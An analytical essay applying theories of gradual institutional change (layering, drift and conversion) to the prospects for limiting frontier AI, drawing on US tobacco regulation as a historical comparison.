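# Layering, drift and conversion as routes to limits on frontier AI

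## What gradual institutional change means and why it might matter for AI limits

Gradual institutional change is a political science term for the way a law, programme or public body can come to do something quite different through a series of small alterations while remaining in place. Jacob Hacker, Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen did much of the work that defined it, mostly in the 2000s and mostly on pensions, health insurance and labour law. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them) is now the business of some of the richest firms in the world, and those firms and their allies would have many chances to stop a treaty restricting it. Although the research on gradual change was not about AI, it bears on whether limits can still arrive through many smaller changes if the industry can block one large agreement.

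*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, a 2010 chapter by Mahoney and Thelen, begins with the British House of Lords. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish this chamber of hereditary aristocrats but never did. Instead, a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life members in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. By the time Mahoney and Thelen wrote, the Lords had become a notable defender of civil liberties. These small steps changed the chamber a great deal, but they also helped it survive.

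Streeck and Thelen's edited volume *Beyond Continuity* (2005) describes institutional change that is "incremental but cumulatively transformative". An older view in the field held that institutions stay much the same until a shock such as a war or a revolution. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, gives the example of German vocational training. An authoritarian government created the system in 1897 to support independent craftsmen against the labour movement. By the late twentieth century it supported the unions, and the most important revisions had come in fairly quiet periods rather than after either world war. This suggests that serious limits on AI might also come without a disaster. But it is one system in one country, and the change took about a century, which is probably too slow for frontier AI.

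### Layering, drift and conversion

Layering means adding new rules or bodies beside existing ones without removing the old. In Mahoney and Thelen's example, a government adds vouchers to a school system. The neighbourhood schools stay open under the same rules, but families can now take their share of the money elsewhere. Over the years, the local funding those schools depend on may no longer be enough to sustain them.

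Drift is a change in what a rule does because circumstances change while its text stays the same. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) uses the minimum wage, a standard example. If a law fixes the wage in dollars and prices then double, the law guarantees half the buying power it once did, though nobody has voted to weaken it. Those who gain from this need only block an update, which Galvin and Hacker observe is usually far easier in American politics than passing one. Blocking an update is also harder for voters to notice. This is why legislators who care about a programme try to write automatic adjustments into it, such as a link to inflation.

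Conversion means turning an existing law or body to a purpose it did not serve before, usually by reinterpreting it. Mahoney and Thelen take the example of the YMCA from older work in sociology. It began with a mainly religious mission, and new leaders turned it into a general community organisation as society became more secular. Laws are often converted in court. German law lets a plant's works council, the body that represents its employees, depart from an industry-wide wage agreement only where this benefits the worker. Thelen describes how employers asked judges to count a pay cut in return for job security as a benefit. They chose the courts because unions and social democrats could have stopped a new law. If the employers had won, a clause that protected central bargaining would have become a way to break it up, without a vote in parliament. As of 2009, the unions had won these cases,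 so the attempted conversion had not succeeded.

Streeck and Thelen listed two more modes: displacement, in which new arrangements gradually push out old ones, and exhaustion, in which an arrangement slowly breaks down from within.

AI policy has candidates for each of the three main modes, although the labels here are an inference and do not come from these authors. A state law that makes developers publish safety plans looks like layering, because it adds to existing consumer and product law. A rule that covers models above a fixed amount of training computation is exposed to drift, because chips and training methods improve while the threshold stays the same. The US government's use of export controls in June 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models looks like conversion. The alternative to all three is revision, the open reform or replacement of a rule, as in a comprehensive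 statute or a treaty.

These modes of change can weaken regulation as well as strengthen it, and much of the founding research is about people using them to shrink public protection. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) argues that American conservatives, after failing in direct attacks on popular social programmes, got much of what they wanted by blocking updates and building private alternatives. The programmes survived but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. An AI company that wanted to make a safety law irrelevant could use the same methods.

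### What makes the AI industry entrenched

An entrenched industry is one whose investment, jobs, allies and political spending make it hard to act against. Investment is the easiest of these to measure. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet alone accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. The total slightly overstates AI investment because it includes some deals unrelated to data centres, and the companies do not all report these commitments in the same way. But it excludes what they have already spent, which *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion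 on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put at over $1 trillion in July.

Past investment creates defenders through a mechanism that Hacker takes from the political scientist Paul Pierson's work on welfare states. Cutting an established programme imposes large losses on a few identifiable people in return for a small gain to everyone else, and the losers organise. A cap on AI training would have much the same effect. A company with a 30-year lease would keep paying rent on a building it could not fully use, and its landlords, lenders, power suppliers and chip makers would all have reason to object, while the benefit (some reduction in risk) would be spread thinly over the whole population. The spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which makes them more dependent on future revenue. Stanciuc also notes a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of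 the money may never pay off. If so, heavy losses might leave the industry with fewer allies, or might make its case for relief from regulation more persuasive.

### Why a treaty is easy to block

A veto point is a stage in decision-making at which one actor can stop a proposal, and treaties have many of them. Governments often negotiate arms and technology treaties by consensus, so a single unwilling state can hold up the text. Each state then has to ratify the treaty under its own constitution. In the United States that takes two thirds of the senators voting, so with all 100 present, an industry with money to spend on politics needs only 34 of them on its side to defeat a treaty. For frontier AI, the United States and China are also veto points, because companies in those two countries build most of the leading models. Neither government would be keen to restrict its own developers while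 the other's continued, and a treaty without either country would fail to cover a large part of frontier development.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty met every one of these obstacles. India refused to join a consensus on the text in Geneva in 1996, so the treaty's supporters had to take it to the UN General Assembly. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, including the United States and China. The US Senate voted it down 51 to 48 in 1999, and China signed but did not ratify it. The treaty is still not in force, even though no industry had trillions of dollars at stake in nuclear tests. Yet for at least the quarter-century after the Senate vote, the five oldest nuclear powers announced no test explosions, under moratoria that each could declare alone. So a limit can hold for a long time without the agreement meant to create it, at least where the governments concerned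 have little wish to do what it forbids.

Large domestic reforms face a milder version of the same problem. Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, a commentary on Hacker's work, points out that the American system has so many veto points that abolishing an established programme is extremely difficult, especially when it has an active constituency. President Clinton's health plan of the 1990s, the usual cautionary example, would have remade the whole insurance system at once, and it was so intricate that opponents could portray it as almost anything. According to a post on Good Authority, a political science site, Hacker applied this lesson in his own proposal for health reform, which would leave employers' insurance alone, build a public plan beside it, and let people move across as the public plan proved cheaper. Hacker was using layering as a deliberate strategy, and he wanted more government,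 not less. But opponents can also block a layer if they see where it is meant to lead, and Congress dropped the public plan before it passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010.

Still, there is some reason to think that small steps are harder to stop, because an actor's power to block change is rarely the same in every area. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of an independent central bank, which may be able to veto changes to financial rules but have no say over welfare. In Thelen's account of German labour reform, unions and the representatives of core workers defeated every attempt, from the right and the left, to replace the social insurance system. But they could not prevent the government from building a separate tier of low-wage "mini-jobs" and means-tested benefits next to it, which changed the labour market anyway. By analogy, an industry that can find 34 senators might have less influence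 over a state legislature, a court or a licensing office. Whether it does is an empirical question. Hacker tied each mode of change to particular conditions, chiefly how easily opponents can block new rules and how much room the old ones leave for interpretation.

### Four grades of limit

"Limits on AI" can mean anything from requiring a company to keep a web page current to banning it from building certain systems. It helps to sort these measures by how much they constrain developers.

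| Grade | What the rule demands | A familiar counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes or files information about a model, a safety plan or an incident | Ingredient lists on food |
| Outside checking | Someone other than the developer tests the model or audits the company | Annual audits of company accounts |
| Conditional release | The developer may not offer the model until it meets a condition, such as a licence or a test result | Approval of new medicines |
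| Ban or cap | Nobody may build a certain kind of model, or train one above a set size | Bans on lead in petrol |

The big change comes between outside checking and conditional release, when someone other than the developer gains the power to block a release. Until then, the developer decides what to build and when to sell it. A company with a reporting duty, meaning a legal obligation to publish or file information, can train any model it likes as long as it reports what is required, and an auditor's bad report need not delay anything. Even under conditional release, the company may be free to train the model and use it in-house, so only a ban or cap limits development itself. This order is based on legal form and may not reflect how much each rule restrains a company in a particular case. A disclosure rule that exposes a company to ruinous lawsuits may restrain it more than a licence that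 officials grant on request.

A reporting duty does not by itself limit development. If disclosure laws multiply and nothing else happens, the gradual route will have made the industry better documented without changing what it builds. The case for this route depends on whether lower grades of constraint lead to higher ones.

Weak laws sometimes become stronger after they pass. Mahoney and Thelen retell the political scientist Robert Lieberman's history of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The provision nearly failed, and the version that passed was more or less deliberately weak. The officials who had to enforce it then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly, until the United States had one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. This required an agency with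 staff, organised groups outside it, access to the courts, and wording loose enough to be read broadly. An AI reporting law that sets up no agency and lets no outsider sue would have few of these. Mahoney and Thelen add that officials can also use their discretion in enforcement to let a strong law weaken.

Mild measures could instead reduce the pressure for stricter ones. The reforms of the House of Lords made it more legitimate and so easier to keep, and a published safety plan might do the same for an AI company by giving legislators something to point to when voters ask what they have done. It can be hard to tell at the time which process is under way. Thelen distinguishes small changes that help an existing system survive from small changes that add up to a different system, and she reports that scholars disagreed about which they were seeing in the same developments in Germany. A strict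 AI rule may follow a mild one only because an accident frightened people, so the dates alone will not settle the question. Better evidence would be a link between the two rules, such as filings under a reporting law that gave a regulator grounds to delay a release, or an agency that began by collecting reports and later won the power to refuse a licence.

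## What the theory predicts about frontier AI

Hacker, and later Mahoney and Thelen, tried to predict which mode of change would occur based on how hard it is to pass a new law and how much room the existing rules leave for interpretation. Each set out the predictions in a four-cell table, but their predictions differ in all four cells, so anyone applying the theory to AI has to choose between the tables or explain the difference.

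### Hacker's two barriers

Hacker begins with people who dislike an existing policy and must decide whether to work within it or replace it. They weigh how easily they can get what they want under it against how hard it would be to replace. If the existing rules already let them do what they like, they may leave alone even a policy that would be easy to repeal. If replacement is very hard, they may try to work within rules that put them at a serious disadvantage.

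The barrier to conversion depends mostly on the policy itself. A traditional public pension sets each retired person's payment by a detailed formula, so the staff who run it have little to decide. A tax break for workplace benefits lets employers choose whether to offer any, what to offer and to whom. The barrier also depends on the policy's supporters. Retired people organise to protect Social Security, the American public pension, whereas recipients of cash assistance for the poor were too weak and divided to defend that programme together when Congress overhauled it in 1996.

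How hard it is to change a policy formally depends on the political system. Hacker draws on the political scientist George Tsebelis, who argued that change gets harder as more actors have to agree, as their views move apart, and as each becomes more united internally. By these measures, large laws were hard to pass in the United States of the 1980s and 1990s, which had two legislative chambers, a president whose party often didn't control Congress, and increasingly polarised parties.

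When both barriers are high, Hacker expects drift, because nobody can reinterpret or replace the policy as circumstances change. When formal change is hard but the existing rules are easy to reinterpret, he expects conversion, as when American employers restructured tax-subsidised workplace benefits. When new laws can pass but the old policy is hard to reinterpret, he expects layering. Conservatives added tax breaks for private retirement accounts each time they gained enough power to legislate but not enough to dismantle public pensions. When both barriers are low, the policy is open to revision, as happened with the 1996 welfare reform.

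Hacker expected that if any of these processes weakened a policy's supporters, the policy would become easier to convert or repeal later. For mild AI rules to lead to strict ones, a similar process would have to strengthen their supporters. An audit requirement, for instance, might create a profession of AI auditors with a reason to defend and extend it. Hacker observes that policies last longer when they create large organisations and benefit organised groups, though a small auditing trade would only modestly offset the influence of the companies it audits.

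### The ERISA clause

Hacker's main illustration of drift shows how little an industry may need to do. In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) to regulate employee benefits, especially pensions. A clause that hardly anyone noticed at the time exempted "self-insured" health plans, which employers finance directly, from state regulation. Until then, only the states had regulated private health insurance, and most plans had come from independent insurers that spread the cost of illness across many firms.

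After 1974, reformers trying to expand health coverage worked mainly through the states, by default, and the clause increasingly obstructed them. Corporations rushed to insure themselves once they saw that this let them escape state rules and stop sharing risk with other firms. After that, they only had to stop Congress from amending the clause. Hacker judges that this was fairly easy, because they had lobbying strength, the subject was complicated, and American institutions make existing law hard to change. Employers and their allies could therefore hold off a government response while risk pooling declined and the number of uninsured people rose.

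The employers themselves gradually reduced what state insurance rules covered by moving their workers into the kind of plan that the clause exempted. AI developers could do something similar with any exemption that depends on how they organise their work, such as one for models that a company uses only in-house. If Congress preempted state AI rules and put little in their place, developers would also have the other advantage that ERISA gave employers, because they would only need to defend an existing law.

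### Mahoney and Thelen's table

Mahoney and Thelen adapted their table from a later version of Hacker's and built on Streeck and Thelen's account of why rules shift. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, describes how Streeck and Thelen treat an institution as a continuing struggle between rule-makers, who write and amend the rules, and rule-takers, who are supposed to comply with them. The rule-makers cannot foresee every case or supervise everyone who applies a rule, their rules may be inconsistent, and conditions change in ways they did not expect. So what people do under a rule departs from its text, and small acts of evasion and reinterpretation can, over many years, turn the institution into something else.

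AI law could easily have such gaps. If a statute requires a safety report before a company "deploys" a model, someone has to decide whether six months of use by the company's own engineers counts. Exhaustion might also occur, for example if an office receives far more incident reports than its staff can read. Mahoney and Thelen left exhaustion out and kept displacement, layering, drift and conversion.

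The kind of change the theory predicts depends on whether defenders of the status quo have strong or weak means of blocking change, and whether the rules give people much discretion in interpretation or enforcement. The theory links each combination to a type of actor, defined by whether that actor wants to keep the institution and whether it obeys the rules.

*Insurrectionaries* want to get rid of the institution and seek its displacement by attacking it openly, sometimes breaking its rules. *Subversives* also want it gone, but they obey the rules while they wait and often build something new at its edges, which makes them agents of layering. Mahoney and Thelen's example is a group of Brazilian health activists under the military dictatorship who worked inside a centralised health system to set up local services on quite different principles, and so prepared for a later universal system.

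*Parasitic symbionts* need the institution to survive because they profit from it, but their actions defeat its purpose and cause drift. In Kenya, swindlers sold forged land titles to people who trusted the new title system. Each fraud relied on that trust and damaged it, and politicians let the problem grow. *Opportunists* have no settled view of the institution and use whatever openings it offers, usually through conversion. In the early 1980s, a Socialist government in France passed laws to strengthen unions by giving workers more say within firms. Employers used ambiguities in those laws to promote company-level bodies that competed with the unions and weakened them further.

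The same organisation can play several of these roles in different places. An AI company might act as an insurrectionary by campaigning openly against a state bill, and as a parasitic symbiont by gaming the tests behind a safety certificate it relies on for public trust. The employers who exploited ERISA also look rather like parasitic symbionts, since they kept to the letter of the law and needed it to stay in force.

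### Where the tables disagree

Set side by side, the two sets of predictions look like this:

| New law is… | Existing rules leave… | Hacker expects | Mahoney and Thelen expect | Their typical actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to pass | Little discretion | Drift | Layering | Subversives |
| Hard to pass | Wide discretion | Conversion | Drift | Parasitic symbionts |
| Easy to pass | Little discretion | Layering | Displacement | Insurrectionaries |
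| Easy to pass | Wide discretion | Revision | Conversion | Opportunists |

Béland and Powell (2016), in *Continuity and change in social policy*, reproduce both tables and mention differences in their dimension labels and definitions of the modes. That understates the disagreement, since the tables don't match in any row. Treating displacement and revision as roughly the same doesn't produce a match, because they appear in different rows.

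Part of the disagreement is about what a veto can stop. In Hacker's account, vetoes stop legislation, but reinterpreting an existing rule does not require a vote, so gridlock pushes people towards conversion. Mahoney and Thelen think that powerful opponents can also veto new ways of interpreting and applying existing rules, which would make conversion difficult in the situation where Hacker expects it.

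They also differ on whether opponents can stop a new layer. Hacker expects layering where the political system lets new policies through, while Mahoney and Thelen expect it where defenders can protect the old institution but cannot prevent additions beside it. In several European countries, for example, Social Democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but failed to keep out voluntary private ones. Both views are plausible, and one has to check case by case whether a particular veto covers additions.

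In Hacker's version, drift happens to policies that leave little room for discretion, such as a minimum wage fixed in dollars. Mahoney and Thelen also count lax enforcement as drift, which does require discretion. Their example is American workplace safety, which has varied with how vigorously each administration enforced the same law. Another of their examples fits their table badly. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by not reassigning parliamentary seats as voters moved to the cities. Mahoney and Thelen call this drift, but a fixed number of seats per district leaves officials little to interpret, so under their table it would be layering. Galvin and Hacker later reserved the term "drift" for cases in which the rules stay formally fixed, while accepting that drift and conversion often overlap in practice.

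### A gridlocked Congress and a willing state

Few published works seem to apply the theory to AI. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) uses historical institutionalism, the wider school to which Thelen belongs, to consider how governments should design new AI agencies. Stix notes that adding an institution is sometimes easier than changing or dismantling an old one, which is close to layering, but the paper is about building institutions and does not rely on either table. The predictions that follow are therefore inferences.

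If the US Congress is too divided to pass an AI law, but export-control statutes give the executive branch broad discretion, the two tables predict different outcomes. Hacker's table predicts conversion, in which officials who want to restrain developers stop waiting for Congress and reinterpret the powers they already have. Mahoney and Thelen's predicts drift, in which those powers remain in law, but the industry's allies resist new uses of them, and enforcement falls behind the technology as companies find ways to comply only formally.

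The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models looks more like conversion. A defender of Mahoney and Thelen could reply that their table predicts conversion here too, since it links conversion to weak vetoes and wide discretion. If the president can direct the licensing agency and nobody can quickly stop it, vetoes over enforcement are weak whatever happens in Congress. This is a fair reply, but the table is hard to prove wrong if analysts decide which vetoes count after seeing the outcome.

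Suppose instead that one fixes the placement in advance. Hacker's prediction would be in doubt if courts regularly struck down the new readings, or if gridlock lasted for years and officials who had broad powers and said they wanted to limit AI still left those powers unused. Mahoney and Thelen's prediction would fail if officials extended export controls to AI models against determined opposition and the extension lasted. A single order that lapsed after a few weeks would be weak evidence either way.

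In a state where the legislature can pass new laws and the existing consumer and product rules are fairly specific, Hacker's table predicts layering, with an AI statute added beside the older rules. Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts displacement, with new rules replacing old ones. State laws that require developers to publish safety plans look like layering, so Hacker's prediction seems to fit better here too, although displacement was never very likely when there were so few AI rules to displace. It would count against Hacker if the legislature repealed the older rules and wrote a single AI code, and against Mahoney and Thelen if it kept adding statutes and left the old ones untouched.

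The answer changes if the state's existing law is loose, for example a general ban on unfair business practices. Hacker would then expect the legislature to rewrite it. Mahoney and Thelen would expect opportunists, perhaps an attorney general or a private law firm, to discover that the old ban covers a new product. Counting lawsuits and changes to the statutes should show which prediction is better. Mahoney and Thelen's would be if most of the pressure on developers came from lawsuits under old statutes that the legislature had left alone.

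The legislature might also do nothing. Béland and Powell describe Peng's study of Japanese immigration policy since the 1990s. Both of Hacker's barriers were low, so his table predicted revision, but change was slow. Peng attributes this to the conflict between a more open policy and a widespread belief in Japan's ethnic and cultural homogeneity. Even when barriers are low, change still requires people who want it and persuade others.

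It is harder to say which institution is changing. Hacker studied popular programmes under attack from conservatives. Frontier AI mostly has no such programme. Developers decide for themselves what to train and release, and this arrangement has powerful defenders. Advocates of limits cannot abolish it, so they are in something like the position of Hacker's conservatives and could try the same methods. But the conservatives could achieve a lot by blocking updates to the programmes, while advocates of limits usually need somebody to pass a law, issue an order or decide a case.

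Drift can also expand a policy. In the four American cases that Galvin and Hacker studied, drift shrank policy in labour law and health care but expanded it in welfare and disability insurance. The reach of a compute threshold would similarly expand if more models crossed it each year, and the industry would then be the side that needed an amendment. It is hard to build a strategy on this, though, because the direction of drift depends on how the technology develops.

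### Who gains when change is hard to see

The main objection to the gradual route is that the methods Hacker's conservatives used may suit the AI industry better than its critics. Galvin and Hacker describe the politics of drift as a contest between organised interests with long time horizons, substantial resources and expertise. That description fits frontier AI companies well, but it fits the groups that want to restrain them less well.

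Conversion has often served business too. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act, which Congress passed in 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade". Corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising was in restraint of trade, and used the act against workers. The French employers did much the same with laws meant to help unions.

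Still, reinterpretation can widen a law's reach or narrow it. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of the commerce clause of the US Constitution, which lets Congress regulate trade between the states. Reformers relied on broad readings of it to consolidate labour rights in the 1930s and to advance civil rights in the 1960s. From the 1990s, a more conservative Supreme Court read it to restrict what Congress could do. An export-control or consumer statute that one administration repurposes to limit AI developers could later be narrowed in the same way. Much would depend on who sits on the courts and who can afford repeated litigation.

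In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers a more general account of when business wins. He studied the rules on corporate control in several rich countries and argued that organised managers largely get to make them, because they have greater lobbying capacity and legislators defer to them. He thought these advantages mattered more than campaign donations. If he is right, an AI company would influence a technical rule less through donations than through legislators' belief that it is the party that understands the subject.

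But these tools work well only while the public is not paying attention. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of Culpepper's book, gives the example of conflicts of interest at accounting firms. This was a dull, technical issue until the collapse of the energy company Enron drew public attention to it, and business then largely lost its ability to shape the outcome. If Culpepper is right, the AI industry's strength should vary by issue. Companies would tend to win on the definition of a "covered model" or the format of an incident report, and to struggle over anything that voters connect with their jobs or their children. Heavy news coverage of AI would not change this by itself, because people can worry about AI without ever hearing how a "covered model" is defined.

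A company with full-time lobbyists will probably notice an obscure rule on AI long before the public does. This weakens part of the appeal of limiting AI through small steps, which is that they may not provoke the opposition that a treaty would. Campaigners can publicise the rule to reach potential supporters, but they then lose whatever advantage there was in being unobtrusive.

Public attention may be worth that drawback, but it is hard to keep. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, which introduces a 2021 journal issue on Culpepper's idea, reports that a topic's salience is not inherent but something people construct. Campaigners can therefore try to make a reporting rule newsworthy, and companies can try to make it boring again. Commenting on that journal issue in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) found that business had changed over the decade but that quiet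 lobbying seemed alive and well, even amid noisy populist politics. Capoccia adds that those who control when a reform comes up for decision can delay it until interest fades and the coalition behind it is harder to hold together. An AI accident might weaken the industry for a time, for example, but a committee chair could let that time pass by scheduling the hearing for the following year.

Galvin and Hacker's findings give some reason to think that industry victories of this kind do not always last. Over time, the people harmed by drift organise. Some belong to the groups that backed the original policy, while others form new groups around problems that did not exist when it was written. Because their opponents control the main venue, they try other venues and settle for second-best fixes, which bring complications of their own. In two of the four cases, health care and welfare, this ended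 in major legislation. So the objection is probably right about technical rules that nobody outside the industry tracks, but weaker where a rule's failure harms people who can find one another. The cases also played out over long periods, and a dangerous model could do harm before a coalition forms.

### Description and explanation

Several political scientists doubt that the modes explain anything. Béland and Powell repeat Béland's 2010 point that it is often unclear whether words like layering and drift explain a change or merely describe it. Calling a state AI law "layering" does not explain why it passed or predict whether anything will follow from it. Béland and Powell also cite Fenger and colleagues, who thought that Mahoney and Thelen's framework hardly counts as a theory if judged by how well it predicts the amount of gradual change, and the rival tables support that judgment.

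Capoccia criticizes how the tables treat power. He thinks discretion and vetoes capture only part of what drives gradual change and, following Culpepper, that the tables are tacitly built around a powerful elite deliberately subverting a policy. They explain much less about how existing institutions help incumbents resist. Besides control over timing, he stresses the categories that an institution has made normal. Where these have taken firm hold, people who reinterpret the rules meet disapproval and tend to fail. Neither table includes this effect, which might matter a good deal for AI. Whether judges and officials have come to think of a model as a product, a publication or a kind of munition affects which readings of an old statute feel natural to them and which feel far-fetched.

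There is also no agreed test for when small changes add up to a large one. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Introduction*, complained that scholars tended to understate change, or to treat every change they saw as a minor adjustment that kept the existing system going. Capoccia answers that unless scholars agree on what an institution's underlying logic is, they risk arguing only about whether to call the same change large or small. For AI, the step from outside checking to conditional release can serve as the test. A single licence requirement would then count as a large change, but ten new reporting duties would not.

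Measurement is the most practical of these problems. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, argued that earlier work lacked clear indicators to tell drift, conversion and layering apart. They proposed observable indicators and checked them against existing studies in political economy. By 2020 Galvin and Hacker, citing this work, thought political scientists had the tools to detect drift. For AI, the evidence of layering would be a dated new rule and an older rule still in force. The evidence of conversion would be a document in which an agency or court adopts a reading it had not used before. Drift requires the most evidence: an unchanged text, a measured change in the technology, a resulting change in which models or companies the rule affects, and preferably a record of a failed attempt to update the text.

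Whether a rule seems to be drifting can depend on when one looks. *Reassessing Policy Drift* (Waddan, Béland and Rocco, 2016) returned to the American pensions and health coverage that Hacker had studied, and argued that research on drift must attend to outcomes, to how governments carry out the reforms meant to counter it, and to the period it covers. Since Hacker's study, Congress had passed the Affordable Care Act, which could reverse some of the drift in health care, depending on how well officials carried it out. Hacker looked back over about thirty years of social policy. Most rules on frontier AI are at most a few years old, so a rule that seems to be drifting today may just be one that legislators have not yet updated.

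## What happened in tobacco, ozone and greenhouse gas regulation

Cigarette companies, makers of ozone-destroying chemicals, and the car and power industries have been regulated for longer than frontier AI, and the rules they faced all started small. Their histories give some idea of how an industry responds and how many years can pass before the first binding limit, meaning a rule in one of the two higher grades (conditional release, or a ban or cap). The sources on these industries rarely use the terms "layering" or "conversion", so the labels are again mostly inferred.

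### Cigarette warnings and local smoking rules

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. By June the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued a rule that would have required every cigarette pack and advertisement to warn of death from cancer. The US Supreme Court recounts in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) that Congress asked the FTC to wait and then passed a milder law in 1965. The law required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It required no warning in advertisements and barred agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs.

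This was layering. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that the companies were the long-run winners, because the law kept states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising and the warning helped the companies defend themselves against smokers who sued. It makes a similar argument about 1970, when Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. A fairness rule had obliged broadcasters to run free anti-smoking messages to balance the advertisements. The messages disappeared along with the advertisements, and the companies moved their marketing elsewhere.

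The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 21% in 2009. Warnings, taxes, news coverage and smoking bans probably all contributed, and it is hard to separate their effects. Warnings work by changing what buyers do, so they suit a product that mainly harms its user better than they suit frontier AI, where many of the harms people fear would fall on those who never chose to use the model.

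Rules about where people could smoke started at the state and local level. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights (2018), a campaign group, traces them to a 1975 Minnesota law and ordinances in several Californian cities around the same time. Californian activists then sought a statewide law through ballot measures in 1978 and 1980, but lost both times to expensive industry campaigns, so they went back to city councils. By the end of 1995, about 1,006 communities had passed some kind of tobacco ordinance, according to *Preemption in tobacco control*, a review of the industry's countermeasures.

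The tobacco industry responded by pressing state legislatures for preemption, a higher government's rule that overrides or forbids lower ones. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) dates the start of this effort to 1985 and reports that 33 states had preempted local rules on smoking, sales to minors or retail licences at some time between 1999 and 2021. Where a state preempted local smoke-free workplace laws, fewer localities passed them. In Illinois, two localities passed such laws during preemption and 27 after its repeal. States that repealed preemption may have been turning against smoking anyway, so the increase cannot all be attributed to repeal. Some towns under preemption still regulated what the state had left open, such as parks or e-cigarettes.

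Statewide smoking rules came slowly, even with a thousand local ordinances in place. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* notes that no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law at the end of 2001. Delaware passed the first in 2002, 27 years after Minnesota's partial one. Congress moved faster on aircraft and extended its smoking ban in steps, which never really happened with the warning labels. The ban covered flights of up to two hours in 1988, flights of up to six hours in 1989, and all flights to and from the United States in 2000. Glantz and colleagues call it the one unequivocal public health victory over tobacco in Congress.

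The Californian episode most closely matches the situation of frontier AI. The industry could win a single large contest but lost many small ones. It then reversed some of those losses by persuading a higher level of government to forbid the small contests.

### The FDA's claim over cigarettes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provided a clear case of conversion when it applied an existing law to cigarettes. Under the law, a 1938 act, a "drug" includes any non-food product "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". For decades the agency told Congress that this did not cover cigarettes unless the seller made health claims for them. In August 1996 it reversed this position and classed nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. On that basis it forbade sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check photo identification, and restricted vending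 machines and most advertising.

Manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued. A trial judge accepted the FDA's authority over tobacco, an appeals court rejected it, and in March 2000 the US Supreme Court sided with the companies by five votes to four. The majority gave two reasons. First, the 1938 act requires the products it covers to be safe, and the FDA had itself found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so if the act applied, the agency would have to ban cigarettes. The FDA answered that a ban would be more dangerous than regulation, because addicts would suffer withdrawal and turn to a black market, but the majority held that this was not the kind of safety the act meant. Second, Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, each time assuming that cigarettes would stay on sale, and had repeatedly rejected bills to put the FDA in charge. The dissenting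 justices thought one could read those laws either way.

The earlier layers therefore helped defeat the conversion. Each of the six laws had looked like a small advance when it passed, but together they became evidence that Congress wanted nothing stronger from the FDA. A federal AI disclosure law could be used in the same way against an agency that later tried to stretch an older statute to cover frontier models. Its drafters could reduce that risk by adding a clause that preserves other agencies' powers, though the industry would have strong reason to resist it.

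An earlier attempt failed faster. In the 1970s, health advocates petitioned the new Consumer Product Safety Commission to regulate high-tar cigarettes. The commission thought it lacked the power to do so. A federal judge ruled in 1975 that it had the power, but Congress took it away in 1976 before the commission could use it.

These episodes give each of the two conflicting tables some support. Bills to regulate tobacco through the FDA kept failing and the wording of the 1938 act was broad, so Hacker's table correctly predicts that someone would attempt conversion. But the attempts failed, which fits Mahoney and Thelen's view that powerful opponents can veto a new reading of an existing law as well as a new law.

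Conversion worked better in the state courts. Starting in 1994, state attorneys general sued the tobacco companies under consumer protection and other existing laws to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In a 1998 settlement, the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, but the settlement placed no limits on the cigarette itself.

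### The statute of 2009 and the treaty of 2003

The United States first put a binding limit on tobacco products themselves in June 2009, 44 years after the first warning label, when Congress gave the FDA the authority the Supreme Court had said it lacked. New tobacco products now needed the agency's approval before sale. The agency could also set standards for existing products, including lower nicotine levels, and its 1996 marketing rules finally took effect.

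Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law and had helped to shape it. Glantz and colleagues list the terms it obtained: the FDA may not ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero, products already on the market in February 2007 needed no approval, and states may not set their own product standards. The law also let states restrict marketing again. Glantz and colleagues argue that any law that freezes the market helps the company with the largest share, and that "FDA regulated" would make a good advertisement. A large AI developer could support licensing for similar reasons. But an exemption for existing products would matter less in AI, because developers replace their models every few months, while a cigarette brand can sell for generations.

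The statute also has some drift built into it, because fees from tobacco companies pay for the FDA's work and, as Glantz and colleagues point out, the law does not adjust them for inflation after 2019. Litigation has slowed other parts of the law. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that an appeals court struck down the FDA's first set of picture warnings in 2012, and that companies won another postponement of the second set in December 2022, thirteen years after Congress asked for them.

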